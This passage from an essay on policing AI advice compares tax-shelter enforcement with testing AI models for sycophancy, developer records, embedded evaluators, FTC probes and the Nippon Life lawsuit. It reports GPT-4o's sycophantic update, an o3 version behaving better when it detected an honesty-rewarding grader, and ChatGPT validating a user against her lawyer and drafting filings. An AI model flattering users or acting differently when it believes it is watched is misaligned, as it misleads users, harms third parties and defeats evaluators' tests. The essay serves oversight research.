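The Texas court objected in April that the IRS had no evidence that most deals meeting its criteria avoided tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. District Court Vacates IRS Listed Transaction Rule for Micro-Captive Insurance Arrangements* (2026). The Tennessee court had accepted criteria that might also catch legitimate insurance, because the IRS had explained how those criteria help it identify deals that may avoid tax. Captive International's *IRS micro-captive ‘transaction of interest’ rules upheld in Ryan LLC case* (2026) says the Texas plaintiffs are appealing to remove the milder label as well.

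The IRS can still list transactions. In July 2026 it added certain arrangements presented as charitable remainder annuity trusts by final regulation (Bramwell, 2026, *IRS Final Rules Identify Certain CRATs as 'Listed Transactions'*). But listing is now slower, so promoters have longer to sell a new product before the largest penalties apply.

Cases over old deals also take years. *IRS to Open Office of Conservation Easements* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that about 1,100 easement disputes were pending in August 2026. *IRS sets up conservation easement office, ends settlement process* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS set up an office to deal with these disputes and is changing how it settles them.

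### Testing the same assistant many times

An AI assistant is much easier to test than a tax advisor. The IRS can't ask a KPMG partner the same question 1,000 times, and even if it could, the partner would remember the earlier times. An assistant without memory treats each new conversation as the first. If it gives a certain kind of bad advice in 1% of conversations, an inspector who runs 300 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing that advice at least once.

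Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* describes a suitable test. The inspector gives the assistant the same letter and task twice, but in one version the user hints at the answer she hopes for. The inspector then compares the two responses' conclusions, confidence, cited authorities, treatment of unfavorable law and recommended actions. The inspector also changes a fact that ought to matter and checks whether the answer changes too. An assistant that disagrees with everyone or refuses to engage also fails. The inspector repeats the test over long conversations because an assistant may give in gradually.

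This test measures whether the user gets a sound answer. To check for harm to someone else, such as a tenant, an inspector could ask for a letter on the landlord's behalf and look for false statements and baseless threats. The inspector would also have to test the version that ordinary people use, with its memory turned on, because even a short profile of the user can increase unwarranted agreement. Even then, a model that detects the test may behave better than usual, as the late version of o3 did when it believed its grader rewarded honesty.

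Repeated testing can also reduce the penalty needed to deter a developer. Suppose a developer gains $10 million by leaving a fault in place. If a regulator has a 10% chance of discovering it, the penalty must exceed $100 million to make that decision unprofitable on average. If cheap tests raise the chance to 90%, a penalty of just over $11 million is enough.

### Lists, logs and incident reports

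For tax shelters, inspectors already have a list of known bad advice. They could ask an assistant for help with each of the 36 transactions on the list in 2022 in 50 different ways, which would take only 1,800 conversations. But a developer could train the assistant to refuse those transactions and leave it willing to help with the next design. Promoters do move on to new designs, as KPMG did when it replaced FLIP with OPIS and then OPIS with BLIPS.

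Nobody has a similar list for landlords' letters or most other everyday advice. A government agency that tried to write one might face the same problems in court as the IRS. If the list carried penalties, the agency would probably need to take public comments, and it might need evidence that most of the answers it described were harmful. Developers can replace a model in months, so a list that took years to write would describe assistants that few people still use. A rule about behavior, such as a ban on inventing facts in a letter, would last longer.

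A developer's records are more complete than any client list. They can show who received an answer, what the user disclosed and exactly what the assistant wrote, unless the user has deleted the conversation, as Krafton's chief executive did. But KPMG's lists named several hundred people who had all bought a shelter, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom have done nothing suspicious. The IRS might get a court to approve a summons for people who asked about one unusual scheme. A request for everyone who asked about home offices would expose many honest taxpayers and do little to identify those who had broken the law.

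Incident reports avoid some of this intrusion because a developer can describe a fault without naming users. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update was a voluntary report of this kind. But reports that start from users' complaints will miss much of the harm to third parties, because a user who likes the advice has no reason to complain. The tenant might complain, but she may not know that an assistant wrote the letter.

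Developers' published rules help an inspector decide what counts as a fault. OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy when it released the faulty version of GPT-4o, so nobody had to argue about whether the behavior was acceptable. But a company can rewrite its own rules, whereas KPMG couldn't repeal the registration requirement.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Test conversations show what an assistant does, but not what the developer knew. The OPIS memo came out because Senate investigators had access to KPMG's internal documents. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions that would uncover similar evidence at an AI company. They include whether executives' pay depends on the number of messages users send, who authorized a release, and whether the company has tested how sycophancy affects paid subscriptions. Most of the questions concern harm to users rather than to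 other people.

Some outsiders now have access that could help answer such questions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

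OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask a group to delay publication.

The redactions matter because the most useful document might also be the most confidential. If an employee wrote a memo comparing the cost of reducing sycophancy with the subscriptions the company would lose, the company could reasonably call the figures commercial secrets. An assessor might still report that the memo existed. A delay matters less for a lasting fault in training than for a fault like GPT-4o's, which OpenAI corrected within days.

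These inspectors also have less power than the ones they resemble. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and KPMG faced prosecution if it broke its agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI arranged these assessments themselves. METR may be willing to criticize a company that gives it access, but the company still decides which inspectors to admit. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully when the factories no longer chose them, though random assignment was only one part of that reform.

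The groups involved are also known mainly for studying dangerous abilities, deceptive behavior and the inner workings of models. Their access could be very valuable for that research even if no one checks whether an assistant helps landlords mislead tenants.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand documents that a company would rather not share. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received such demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*,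 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. Under that power it usually can't fine a company for a first violation, only for breaking an FTC order or a more specific rule. A developer could therefore make a calculation like Ritchie's for a first offense, although an order can impose years of outside supervision, and an investigation is itself expensive and embarrassing.

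Deception law also covers some victims better than others. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers a model toward objectives they didn't ask for. The statement is mainly about state laws that might lead developers to alter accurate answers. It doesn't mention sycophancy, but Stanford Law School suggests that it could cover a model trained to keep users talking. The designer who wanted an honest answer about her holiday could be a victim under that reading. But a landlord who asked for a frightening letter and got one was not deceived, and the tenant was not the consumer.

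The proposal could even discourage a developer from quietly protecting third parties. If an assistant secretly weakened the landlord's letter to protect the tenant, it would be pursuing an objective the landlord hadn't asked for. The developer could avoid much of this problem by publishing its policy and having the assistant tell the landlord what it won't write.

### A lawsuit from outside the conversation

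In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer is suing over advice ChatGPT gave to someone else. Graciela Dela Torre settled a dispute with Nippon over disability benefits in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he refused because she had signed a release. She gave his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it said yes. According to the complaint, she then dismissed her lawyers, and ChatGPT drafted a motion to reopen the settlement. Nippon then had to deal with dozens of filings in two lawsuits.

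Nippon accuses OpenAI of practicing law in Illinois without a license. It also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking so that it could collect training data, and that this design shaped its advice. Nippon might win without proving the second allegation. Stanford Law School points out that drafting the motion could count as unauthorized practice whether or not ChatGPT flattered Dela Torre. A victory would show that a third party can hold a developer responsible, but not necessarily that training on user approval caused the harm.

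Nippon wants the court to order OpenAI to stop practicing law in the state. To make that order enforceable, a judge would have to decide which questions ChatGPT must refuse to answer, when it must refuse them, and how to measure compliance. A ban on applying the law to anyone's circumstances would be easy to state, but it would take away the only legal help some people can afford.

Stanford Law School proposes that an assistant handle requests more strictly as the stakes rise. When a user wants a recommendation for her own case or a document to file or sign, the assistant would ask for missing facts, separate her claims from the record and present the arguments against her. If she mentioned a final judgment, a deadline or a lawyer she already had, it would stop and send her to a lawyer. Dela Torre would have met both conditions. The landlord would meet only the first if he signed his letter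 and mentioned no final judgment, deadline or lawyer, so the assistant could still write the letter after raising the tenant's side.

Nippon could sue because it had lawyers, received every filing and found out that ChatGPT was involved. The tenant has only the letter, and even if she suspected an assistant had written it, she would have to sue to see the conversation, which could cost more than the rent in dispute.
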